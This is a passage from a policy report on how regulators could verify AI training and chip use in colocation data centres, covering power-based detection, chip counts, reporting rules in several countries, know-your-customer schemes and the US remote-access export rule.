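They also tried eight ways in which an operator might disguise training, and only extreme changes to the training schedule were effective. The strongest of these changes hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a training experiment, that change required 93% more computing to reach the same result. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the increase might differ for a frontier model.

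All the power traces were simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they built the inference part themselves and did not check it against real traces. One job took 90% of the AI load, with eight smaller jobs in the background. That arrangement resembles the invented single-tenant hall but not a retail colocation floor with dozens of customers, where the owner would do better to meter each customer's supply separately.

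The tracker detects a regular cycle, which other work can also have, so an alarm would not prove that a tenant was training a model. Kimpson and colleagues cite large-batch inference, such as a bulk evaluation of a model. Smaller training jobs that a rule permits could also trigger the alarm. A facility owner that reported every alarm as a training run would sometimes wrongly accuse a tenant.

Newer hardware may weaken the signal. Large swings in power cause problems for the grid, so NVIDIA has put energy storage in the power supplies of its GB300 racks to smooth the electricity they draw. If the storage evens out each cycle, a meter outside the rack may record an almost flat line. Kimpson and colleagues note that the meter would then have to be closer to the chips, which in colocation means inside the tenant's equipment.

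### Sensors inside the tenant's equipment

In the laboratory, sensors close to a chip have worked well for detecting what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work (including an idle chip). Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training was most recognisable when the chip updated the model's parameters, because its power draw briefly fell.

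Gargiulo and Kulp recorded four kinds of disguised training and tested whether a classifier could detect each kind after learning from the other three. It detected three of the kinds at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the parameter update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises all slowed training, by 28% to 69%. The tests used a single GPU, so the accuracy on other hardware is unknown.

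*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that uses no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what it will run, the inspector records the chip's current while the chip runs that work, and the monitor flags anything that looks different. With 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

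The reference recording is the monitor's weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. But the monitor could miss hidden training if the recording contained training, without raising any alarm on declared work. A facility owner could not make a reliable reference alone because it does not know what is running during the recording. The tests were also limited to a small model of 168 million parameters on one chip.

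The facility owner's usual rights would not cover either probe, because someone has to open the server or reach the cables inside it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. An authority could require the tenant to allow this and the facility owner to admit the inspector.

Chips also have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases. The readings do not expose the model or its training data, so tenants might be more willing to share them.

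In colocation, though, the counter readings come from software on the tenant's side, and the facility owner doesn't have them. A tenant that rents out computing could use the readings to check its customers if it controlled the software that collects them. Under a bare-metal contract, the customer may run the operating system and could falsify the results. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that a company that controls the whole software stack could also falsify what it reports to a regulator, unless the chips had tamper-resistant reporting built in.

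The traffic between chips might also help show what they are used for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) suggests that a classifier could recognise frontier training by the number of chips involved, their steady heavy use and the way they communicate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) is more doubtful, because inference also spreads work across the chips in a server, and a single large customer could split one big job into several that look innocuous. Both papers assess these signals by reasoning, and neither reports accuracy figures comparable to those for power. The tenant or its customer would hold the relevant data, because the traffic stays on their own network.

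### How many chips can 18 megawatts feed?

Section one's estimate of about 13,000 H100s for the invented hall came from a rule of thumb that doubles the chips' rated power. Figures for whole servers and racks give a better idea of the uncertainty. Suppose the 18 megawatts include cooling and other building systems, and the hall uses 1.2 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computing equipment. That leaves 15 megawatts for the equipment. Suppose also that it all goes to AI servers, although in practice storage and separate network switches would take a share.

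The manufacturer rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found that even demanding training runs used on average no more than 76% of this, or about 7.75 kilowatts (*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*). For the GB300 rack, RDP gives 120 kilowatts. The reseller ServerSimply gives 132–140 kilowatts in a blog post, *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, citing a brochure from the server maker Supermicro. The table uses the lowest and highest of these figures.

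The last column shows peak computing speed with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. It is based on Nvidia's published rates of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for one H100 and 3.6 × 10¹⁷ for a GB300 rack.

| Hardware and assumed draw | Servers or racks | GPUs | Peak 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers at 10.2 kW | 1,470 | 11,760 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| H100 servers at 7.75 kW | 1,934 | 15,472 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |
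| GB300 racks at 120 kW | 125 | 9,000 | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| GB300 racks at 140 kW | 107 | 7,704 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The same electricity could therefore power between about 7,700 and 15,500 chips. The GB300 hall has fewer chips than either H100 hall but more computing power, up to twice as much. Epoch AI's estimate for the Johor site, which it believes has both H100 and B300 chips, fits this pattern. It works out at about 1,230 H100 equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with 784 for the H100 servers at their full rating. This is only a consistency check, because Epoch AI also worked from the chips' published efficiency.

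If the facility owner knows the type of hardware, the range narrows, but the owner still cannot determine the number of chips from the meter. Suppose a tenant declares 1,470 H100 servers and the computing equipment draws 11.4 megawatts. That is 76% of the declared servers' total rated power, the share expected from Newkirk and colleagues' upper figure for a hall busy with training. But 1,118 servers running at their full rating would draw the same amount. About 350 of the declared servers, with 2,800 GPUs, could be missing, and the owner could not tell from the power reading alone.

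A larger discrepancy would be harder to explain. If the tenant had declared only 500 of these servers, their combined rating would be 5.1 megawatts, so a steady draw of 11.4 megawatts would mean the hall contained a good deal of other equipment. An authority could reasonably ask what that equipment was, though it might be ordinary cloud servers with little use for AI.

Low power readings are weaker evidence, because the tenant may not have installed its chips yet or may lack customers. According to a deputy minister cited in w.media's *Data centers in Malaysia consume 50% of declared demand; risks stranded assets* (2025), Malaysia's data centres used 603 megawatts in June 2025, 47% of the maximum demand they had declared, so a half-empty hall is not unusual. But idle chips still use some power. In tests by Kimpson, Baker and Graham in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), an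 A100, an older Nvidia chip rated at 400 watts, drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle. A tenant's claim to have thousands of GPUs switched on would therefore be false if its hall drew almost no power.

Those tests mainly examined whether electricity use limits how much computing a known machine could have done, and they showed that it does so only weakly. On the A100, the energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the number format. An inspector with a power meter and a trusted declaration of the official work could not rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times the machine's whole capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. Under the most restrictive conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, which included re-running the declared work, the hidden computing that could not be ruled out fell to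 0.059 times that capacity. A facility owner would need the tenant's records as well as meter readings to show whether a training run had passed a legal threshold.

### US rules on reporting large clusters

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained two kinds of reporting duty. The first fell on model developers and concerned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The second required companies, individuals and organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

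The order did not define "acquire", "develop" or "possess", which matters little when one company builds a data centre, buys the chips and runs them. In the hypothetical hall, the financing vehicle acquired the chips, while the neocloud possesses them under its lease and probably also "developed" the cluster by assembling it, so both could have to report the same machines. The model developer has logical control but would not ordinarily possess computers that it rents over a network.

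It is less certain whether the order covered the facility owner. The owner has physical custody of the cluster, which arguably amounts to possession, especially if the contract contains the bailment clause that Morgan Lewis recommends for valuable GPUs. An owner that built a hall for one particular cluster might also have helped to "develop" it. But the more natural reading is that the order covered companies with rights over the machines, and a licence to keep equipment in someone else's building gives the building's owner no such rights. If the government had wanted reports from facility owners, it would have been safer to name them.

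The order set a provisional threshold for clusters of machines in one data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. It did not specify the number format in which to count those operations. The invented hall would fall below the threshold if it held H100 servers, or if it held GB300 racks and their operations were counted in 8-bit arithmetic. However, RDP gives each GB300 rack 1.08 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the 107 to 125 racks in the hall would reach between 1.2 and 1.35 × 10²⁰, above the threshold. The facility owner could not have determined from its electricity bill whether the hall exceeded the threshold.

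The same problem arises at a larger scale in CoreWeave's six halls at Applied Digital's site. The halls have 150 megawatts for computing equipment, enough to run about 14,700 H100 servers at full rated power. Together, the servers would exceed 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic only if fast links joined the halls into one cluster. Applied Digital might be able to trace cables between the halls, but CoreWeave would know the network's speed and layout.

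In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed a regulation to make these reports quarterly. It would have required US companies and individuals to notify BIS if they were "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster over the threshold, or planned to within six months. BIS kept the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the networking speed in the threshold to 300 gigabits per second.

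"Coming into possession" describes a tenant that takes delivery of leased chips. It describes a facility owner less well, since the owner only lets the tenant bring machines into a building it already has. For many leased clusters, the hardware owner and the tenant would still each have filed a report. BIS could have matched the two if reports had to identify the machines and the site.

BIS took comments on the proposal until October 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The United States therefore never tested whether having custody of a building counted as possessing the cluster inside it.

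### Energy reporting in the EU and Germany

European governments already collect data from facility owners for purposes other than regulating AI. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires annual reports on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. The reports cover the site's total electricity use, the share that goes to computing equipment, water use and waste heat. The operator of a colocation site can measure most of this with its own instruments.

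Other indicators depend on the tenants. Server and storage capacity, for example, vary with the machines tenants have installed, and perhaps only they and their carriers know the volume of data traffic. The operator has to file the report but can give accurate figures for these indicators only if its tenants supply them.

An AI regulator could use the EU reports to find out where large amounts of computing equipment are and how much electricity it uses. The reports have no entry for the number of GPUs or the purpose of the computing. An authority could add questions about both to the existing form, but a colocation operator would have to pass those questions on to its tenants.

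Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, divides the duties more clearly between those who operate a data centre and those who operate the information technology (IT) inside it. In colocation, these would normally be the facility owner and the tenant. The site operator must publish information about the data centre's energy use each year. Above certain sizes, both the site operator and the IT operator must run an energy or environmental management system, a formal procedure for measuring consumption and finding savings. Anyone who runs a data centre for outside customers must also tell them how much energy is attributable to them each year.

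The German approach takes into account that an efficient building can contain wasteful servers, which the facility owner can do little about. The same reasoning applies to AI reporting, since the owner is responsible for the meters and the tenant for the machines. But the German act covers energy, so an IT operator could meet its duties without revealing whether it trains models or hosts websites.

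### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia is considering a law under which the government would collect electricity data and chip numbers. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on 12 November 2026, amid allegations that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the cloud company Megaspeed, had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a Reuters report, says data centre applicants would disclose who would operate the sites, where they would be, and how many GPUs they were bringing in. Malaysiakini adds that the government wants details about the large cloud companies involved and would keep monitoring sites after approval. Of 117 approved projects, 55 were operating.

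Johari later clarified that the law would require data centres to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This would exempt many ordinary sites, but someone would have to decide which GPUs are subject to the controls. The tenant can check the model numbers against the US rules, but a facility owner that had to make the declaration would depend on the tenant's answer. The list of reportable chips would also change whenever the US changed its controls.

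The plan could also misidentify the importer. In colocation, the tenant or hardware owner usually brings in the GPUs, often long after the facility owner has applied to build the site. When applying, the facility owner may not have a tenant or know which chips will be installed. If the bill requires facility owners to report "GPUs imported by the data centre", an owner whose building is full of tenants' GPUs might truthfully report zero. The bill could avoid this by requiring whoever imports or installs the chips to report them, and the facility owner to confirm that they are on the site.

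Electricity data would provide a limited check on those declarations, as the 18-megawatt example shows. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that reliable verification would require physical inventories or a way to track individual processors. It notes that Johari had not said whether operators would report models and serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites. If operators did not report serial numbers, a tenant could export newer GPUs and replace them with older ones without changing the total. Import records, or the monthly export reports under the US remote-access rule, could provide an independent count of chips but would not show where each one is now.

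Another part of the plan may make the electricity data more useful. Malaysia intends to charge data centres for all the capacity they reserve, so a site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would also pay for the unused 50. Johari said the aim is to stop companies from reserving power years before they need it. If it works, fewer halls will have large reservations and little load, and those that do will be easier to spot.

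Malaysia's government expects to present the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to parliament in 2027. The Digital Ministry is still drafting it, and the details could change. According to The Jakarta Post, Malaysia has controlled the export and transit of high-performance US chips since July 2025. Those controls do not require a facility owner to report who uses chips that stay in the country.

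Johari's ministry admitted in November that it did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that this was understandable, because operators had not previously had to disclose such information and most had confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that colocation operators "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users of the computing capacity". A law could override the confidentiality agreements, but a facility owner cannot identify users it doesn't know. The bill would therefore need to put a separate reporting duty on tenants and on the companies that resell their computing.

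## Do know-your-customer proposals written for cloud providers reach a facility owner?

The main proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks on AI computing apply to companies that rent out chips. In colocation, such a company is usually a tenant, so the proposals would place few duties, if any, on a facility owner that supplies only space, power and cooling. China, by contrast, licenses colocation and server rental in the same category. Even there, a facility owner checks its own customers and may never learn who rents computing from them.

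### A scheme modelled on banking

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make "compute providers" check their customers much as banks do. At the time, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their rental over a network. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses that gap.

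Egan and Heim define a compute provider as "an entity providing access to computing power and infrastructure", which usually means a cloud company. A facility owner provides infrastructure in the everyday sense, since thousands of AI chips need a building and a large power supply. But it doesn't provide access to computing power, and much of their know-your-customer scheme relies on information that only a company renting out chips would have.

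The threshold is the clearest example. Full checks would apply only to customers whose total computing use reaches a set number of operations. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount developers used to train models such as GPT-4, which they expected to catch only a handful of models in 2023, and reviewing the level regularly. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total from their own invoices:

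operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Suppose the neocloud in the invented hall rents all 13,000 of its H100s to one customer. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 34% utilisation, the rate Heim and colleagues assume in a similar calculation, the cluster performs about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It would reach 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a common outside estimate for GPT-4, in about 52 days. Egan and Heim recommend warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would come on about days 26 and 42. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the neocloud would have to end its access.

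The facility owner's bills would look much the same whether one customer used the chips for 52 days or ten customers used them for about five days each.

A customer near the threshold would have to give the provider its proof of incorporation, a list of directors, and the name, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who ultimately owns or controls the company. The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into companies that sublet the computing. It would then watch for changes, such as a pattern of use that did not fit the stated purpose.

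Providers would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest signs such as being on the Entity List, having owners based in a country of concern, having funding from an unclear source, and requesting far more computing than current frontier models need. Providers would also keep records of the customers they refused. The government could order a provider to pause or stop supplying a customer that broke the rules.

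A facility owner could do most of this paperwork for its own tenant. A landlord can search company registers and sanctions lists as easily as a cloud company can, and Applied Digital's lease with CoreWeave already lets the landlord ask who owns a company that wants to take over space. The owner could not do the monitoring, because it doesn't see where users log in from or how many chips each one uses.

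Egan and Heim leave open whether the scheme should also cover hardware suppliers and companies that use their own computing. They expect either extension to need new legal authority. The financing vehicle in the invented hall might count as a hardware supplier, but the facility owner would still be outside the scheme unless lawmakers added it.

The in-house extension matters for colocation because a developer that leases a hall directly and installs its own chips has no neocloud or other outside compute provider to check it. The facility owner may then be the only other company able to confirm who the developer is. A scheme limited to cloud companies would miss this arrangement, which is the only one in which a facility owner's check identifies the end user.

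### Four roles for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, a later paper by Heim, Egan and a larger group, gives compute providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. It assumes that the provider controls both the building and the machines. A facility owner without logical control could perform part of each role, but some of those parts would be much more useful than others.

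The facility owner can help most with security. Heim and colleagues divide the provider's security work into physical, infrastructure and network security. In colocation, the facility owner handles the locks, guards and cameras, while the tenant does most of the rest, including updating the servers' built-in software, disposing of old hardware safely and keeping customers' work separate. Physical security is essential because firewalls do little against someone who can carry a server out of the building. Heim and colleagues think the usual protections are good enough against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against state-backed hacking groups.

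Record keeping is more limited. Heim and colleagues list five kinds of data: customer details, billing records, measurements of the whole cluster, measurements of each server, and the customer's code and data. Of these, a facility owner has only its tenant's details, its own bills and the power readings. Cloud companies already collect most of the first three kinds and some of the fourth for business reasons, so Heim and colleagues consider record keeping highly feasible for them. That reasoning does not apply to a facility owner, because it never had most of this data.

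Verification would be even harder for a facility owner. A cloud company could ask a customer to declare what it was running and compare the declaration with the number of chips used, the hours they ran and the traffic between them. The facility owner has no contract with the developer, so it has no declaration to compare. If the tenant passed one on, the owner could test it only against the electricity supply, with the limits described in the previous section. Heim and colleagues note that even a cloud provider cannot currently confirm which training data a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data.

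Heim and colleagues rate closing a single customer's account as a highly feasible form of enforcement, because cloud providers control their hardware through both physical access and management software. A cloud provider could also reduce a customer's share of the chips while it investigated. A facility owner has only physical access, so it would have to cut off a whole rack or hall.

If a legislator borrowed the wording of the study's footnote, the law would give all four roles to whoever owns and operates the data centre. In colocation, that company would be responsible for verifying AI training that it cannot see.

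### The US proposal for infrastructure as a service

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a cloud service in which customers choose their own software, to verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would implement two executive orders. Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, called for the identity checks as a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers. Order 14110, from 2023, added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models and made US providers responsible for checks by their foreign resellers.

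Whether the proposal covers a facility owner depends on the definition of an IaaS product. Such a product must provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and let the customer use them to run software that is "not predefined". According to Steptoe's *Commerce proposes significant new regulations on AI training and IaaS providers*, it counts as a US product if a US person owns it or if it operates on US territory.

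A facility owner that sells internet connections to its tenants could conceivably be providing "networks". But a colocation tenant runs its software on its own servers, and the connection only carries the results. BIS also describes IaaS as a way to use "servers offered for rent or lease" without paying the direct costs of maintaining and operating them, and a colocation tenant does pay those costs. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a note by Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, cites another part of the definition, under which the customer typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware. A colocation tenant normally does, so although the word "typically" leaves some room for argument, the natural reading excludes ordinary colocation.

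The neocloud clearly falls within the definition. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) explains that the definition covers "unmanaged" services, where the provider only has to keep the product available. It also covers "dedicated" services, which give one customer a whole physical machine, so a bare-metal contract would not exempt a neocloud. A facility owner that rented out a few of its own servers would be a provider for those servers, but not for the rest of its building.

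It is less clear whether the definition covers a company that leases chips to the neocloud. Read literally, it does, because the company supplies whole machines on which the neocloud can run any software. But under a triple-net lease the neocloud pays for upkeep, which does not fit BIS's description of the service. The wording therefore comes closer to covering the hardware owner than the facility owner, even though the hardware owner may never have visited the data centre.

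The proposed duties would apply to the neocloud and to resellers of its computing. A US reseller would itself count as a provider. A foreign reseller would have to verify its own foreign customers, and the American provider would have to ensure that it did. In the invented hall, an American neocloud would check a foreign reseller, which would check a foreign developer. The order also requires rules for identifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", but these words refer to people who rent computing, not floor space.

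Public comments on the proposal focused heavily on which online services it should cover. The software trade association BSA read the definition as excluding services in which the provider supplies a ready-made platform or application. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body whose members include data centres, thought the definition so vague that it could cover blogging platforms and cloud storage, and noted that the proposal did not define "predefined". These comments concerned the boundary between infrastructure and software, whereas colocation lies at the boundary between infrastructure and real estate. A definition that named colocation as covered or exempt would settle whether the rule applies to it.

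The coalition also argued that providers would have to identify every customer, because they couldn't otherwise tell which ones were foreign. It cited a presidential advisory committee, which had concluded in 2023 that verifying the identity of foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse of American infrastructure. Several commenters had similarly told BIS earlier that skilled attackers would get around the checks.

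This evidence is weaker for large AI clusters than for hacking. BIS describes attackers who rent servers briefly and quickly move to replacements. A company that has installed thousands of GPUs under a ten-year contract can't switch so quickly. Developers who rent the chips over a network can move more easily, but few sellers can offer them thousands of connected chips at short notice.

BIS also proposed exemptions for providers that follow approved practices to deter abuse. In *IST submits comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology supported developing this alternative because of the downsides of identity checks, and asked BIS to specify what such a programme must contain. In colocation, exempting the neocloud could leave nobody with a duty to identify the reseller, since the facility owner has none. An exemption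 designed to deter hacking would not necessarily help an authority find out who was training a model.

The proposal appears to have stalled. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page on the automated website FR Tracker, listed no matching final rule in February 2026, although such a tracker could miss one. A presidential notice of March 2026 on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, still lists Order 13984 among the measures against foreign hackers. The identity checks therefore still have a basis in an executive order, while the reports on AI training lost theirs when Order 14110 was revoked. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to check their customers.

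### China licenses colocation directly

China's telecoms regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, classes companies as "internet data centre" businesses if they house and maintain customers' servers in their machine rooms or if they rent out servers and storage. Both kinds of company need a licence, so if the invented hall were in China, a facility owner selling colocation and a neocloud renting out servers would normally each need one.

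China's law against telecoms and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires identity checks for server hosting as well as for cloud services and domain name registration. Before agreeing to provide any of these, a company must ask for the customer's real identity information, and it must refuse service if the customer does not supply it. A Chinese colocation company therefore cannot argue, as an American one could under the IaaS proposal, that identity checks apply only to companies that own the servers.

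The disconnection duties mostly concern what customers publish. Internet access providers must not connect websites that are not registered with the authorities. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators that find prohibited information from their users to stop transmitting it, keep a record and report it. The ministry has also required data centre licensees to have systems for monitoring and blocking such content.

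Training a model does not involve publishing anything, so it would not normally trigger these duties. Cutting the hall's internet connection might not stop a training run, because most of the run's traffic stays between the servers. China's system does show that a government can require a colocation company to identify customers and disconnect them. To use the same power against unauthorised AI training, the authorities would need to define the breach differently and find someone who could detect it.

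China has also tried to limit resale. A 2017 ministry notice barred licensed data centre companies from subletting IP addresses and bandwidth to others to run their own data centre or internet access businesses. In principle, each company that sells computing in its own name should have a licence and identify its own customers. The rule reduces the number of unlicensed companies in the chain, but the facility owner still isn't responsible for checking its tenant's customers.

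### A shell company and a reseller

A facility owner can usually identify its tenant. It can identify the tenant's customers only if the tenant names them, and it often cannot verify what the tenant says. The table shows this for the invented hall.

| Company | Its direct customer | What it can check | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing vehicle | Neocloud | Ownership, finances, chips on lease | Who rents the computing |
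| Facility owner | Neocloud | Ownership, finances, power use | The reseller and the developer |
| Neocloud | Reseller | Ownership, payments, chip-hours | The developer |
| Reseller | Developer | Ownership, payments, stated purpose | Whether the developer is acting for someone else |

Suppose a developer on the Entity List wants the whole hall. It would be refused under its own name, so an associate registers a new company, with no staff or trading history, which signs the colocation contract in place of the neocloud. A check limited to the tenant's name would approve the company because its registration is genuine and it is only a few weeks old, so it does not appear on sanctions lists.

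Asking about ownership helps, but the developer can prepare for that too. Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is someone who holds at least 25% of a company or exercises substantial control over it. If five associates each own 20%, none of them qualifies through shareholding alone. The developer still qualifies because it controls the company, but the facility owner would need other evidence of that control, such as who appoints the directors or lends the company money.

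The facility owner does have a commercial reason to look further. A new company without income can't credibly promise years of rent on 18 megawatts, so the owner would probably demand a guarantee, a large deposit or proof of funding. The guarantor's name could reveal more than the share register. But if the shell company paid several years' rent in advance, the owner would no longer have that commercial reason, even though the regulatory concern would be greater. A KYC duty would oblige the owner to still ask where the money came from.

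Public registers may not show who owns a tenant. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US duty on companies to report their beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less of a problem. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from this duty. A facility owner would therefore depend heavily on documents from the tenant, and an authority would still need investigators who could verify them.

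In another version of the example, the tenant is an honest, well-known neocloud and the developer on the Entity List rents through the reseller. However thoroughly the facility owner checks the neocloud's owners, accounts and directors, it will find everything in order and will not discover the developer.

The owner could ask the neocloud for its customer list, but contracts like those in section two give the owner little right to the names of customers who only log in remotely. The neocloud may have promised its customers confidentiality, and if it did not know the developer either, it could truthfully name only the reseller.

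Any list would also go out of date quickly, because the reseller can replace a customer by opening a new account. A facility owner that checked the list once a year could miss a training run that began and ended between checks.

If the tenant lied, the owner would have almost no evidence to check the answer against. The neocloud has more because it sees payments, login addresses and chip-hours, although a customer can disguise some of these. The reseller sells directly to the developer, but if it depends on that developer for most of its income, it may also have the strongest reason not to ask questions.

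### Is it worth checking only the tenant?

The case for applying know-your-customer rules to facility owners is easiest to make on cost, because they have far fewer customers than large cloud companies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that BIS had estimated 20 minutes and $39 for each identity check, when a 2022 survey of banks put the cost of a customer review at between $500 and $4,500. A cloud company with a million small customers would pay $39 million at BIS's rate, or between $500 million and $4.5 billion at the banks' rates. A retail colocation site with 200 customers would pay $7,800, or between $100,000 and $900,000. A wholesale owner with one tenant would pay $4,500 at most, on a contract that may be worth billions of dollars.

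The time a check takes also matters little for a facility owner. The coalition cites reviews that took banks from 31 to 210 days. A delay like that would drive away a customer who wanted a virtual server within minutes, but a large AI hall often takes longer to build and fit out than such a review takes to finish. If the owner started when negotiations began, it could complete even a slow check before any chips arrived.

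A check by the facility owner would also give an authority information from someone other than the tenant. It would catch a prohibited company that tried to rent a hall in its own name or through a poorly disguised front company, and it would identify a developer that leased directly. If the authority later became suspicious of a site, it would know which company to question about the servers, and the tenant could not easily deny having been there.

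One objection to checking tenants is that the companies a government most wants to stop would avoid becoming tenants. If only the tenant had to pass a check, a prohibited developer could rent from a respectable neocloud or through its reseller. The check might then mainly impose paperwork on tenants that were never a concern. Facility owners also have an incentive not to look too hard, since rejecting a tenant could leave a hall empty for months. As a warning from banking, Egan and Heim report that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but customers also became more evasive.

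Officials might also treat a checked tenant as a checked user. A government could have a complete register of colocation tenants and still not know who trained models in their buildings. The register would be most misleading for halls run by neoclouds, which rent computing power to other users.

These objections are strong reasons not to rely on the tenant check alone, but the check is still worth requiring. It costs little in large halls, and if it forces a prohibited developer to rent through a neocloud, the neocloud can count the developer's chip-hours and close its account. That advantage disappears if the neocloud has no duty to check its customers. The case is weaker in retail colocation, where most customers have too little electrical power for large-scale AI. A rule could reasonably exempt retail customers below a set number of kilowatts, which the facility owner can measure. It could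 also count companies under common ownership as one customer, so that a large tenant couldn't avoid the check by dividing its order among shell companies.

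## Whom does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 bind?

The rule clearly binds companies that supply advanced AI chips to data centres outside the United States, and companies that rent out computing power from those chips. It is less clear whether it binds a facility owner that only houses the chips. BIS published the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. BIS could still amend it after a comment period that runs until 19 January 2027.

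The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control who may receive sensitive American goods, software and technology. The KYC proposals in the previous section would apply to companies that sell a particular service. Export controls apply to an item wherever it goes, and they can bind anyone who ships it, passes it on or puts it to a forbidden use, including foreign companies. A facility owner that falls outside every definition of a cloud provider may therefore still have duties because of the chips in its building.

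### Why renting chips used to be outside export controls

In January 2009, BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The chips stayed where they were, and the customer received only the results of the computation.

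This distinction became important after the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared free to rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips while demand in China fell. Smugglers probably took some of those chips to China, but data centres had little need to smuggle chips if they could legally rent out the same computing power.

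In its press release, BIS (2026) justified the new rule by arguing that companies could use data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also argued that controls on remote access should match those on physical shipments. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people would call AI.

BIS had already begun to look at data centres as well as shipments. In October 2024 it created an approval programme to let selected data centres receive chips faster. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, split the programme in two. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS wanted to allow for data centres where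 different parties own the site, guard it, own the computers, protect them from hackers and use them. Colocation data centres fit this description well. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the new rule repeals most of it, including the data centre programme.

Guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at sales to data centres above 10 megawatts. A facility owner could have checked from its own electrical equipment whether its site exceeded that limit, but the new rule's threshold depends on who uses the computing.

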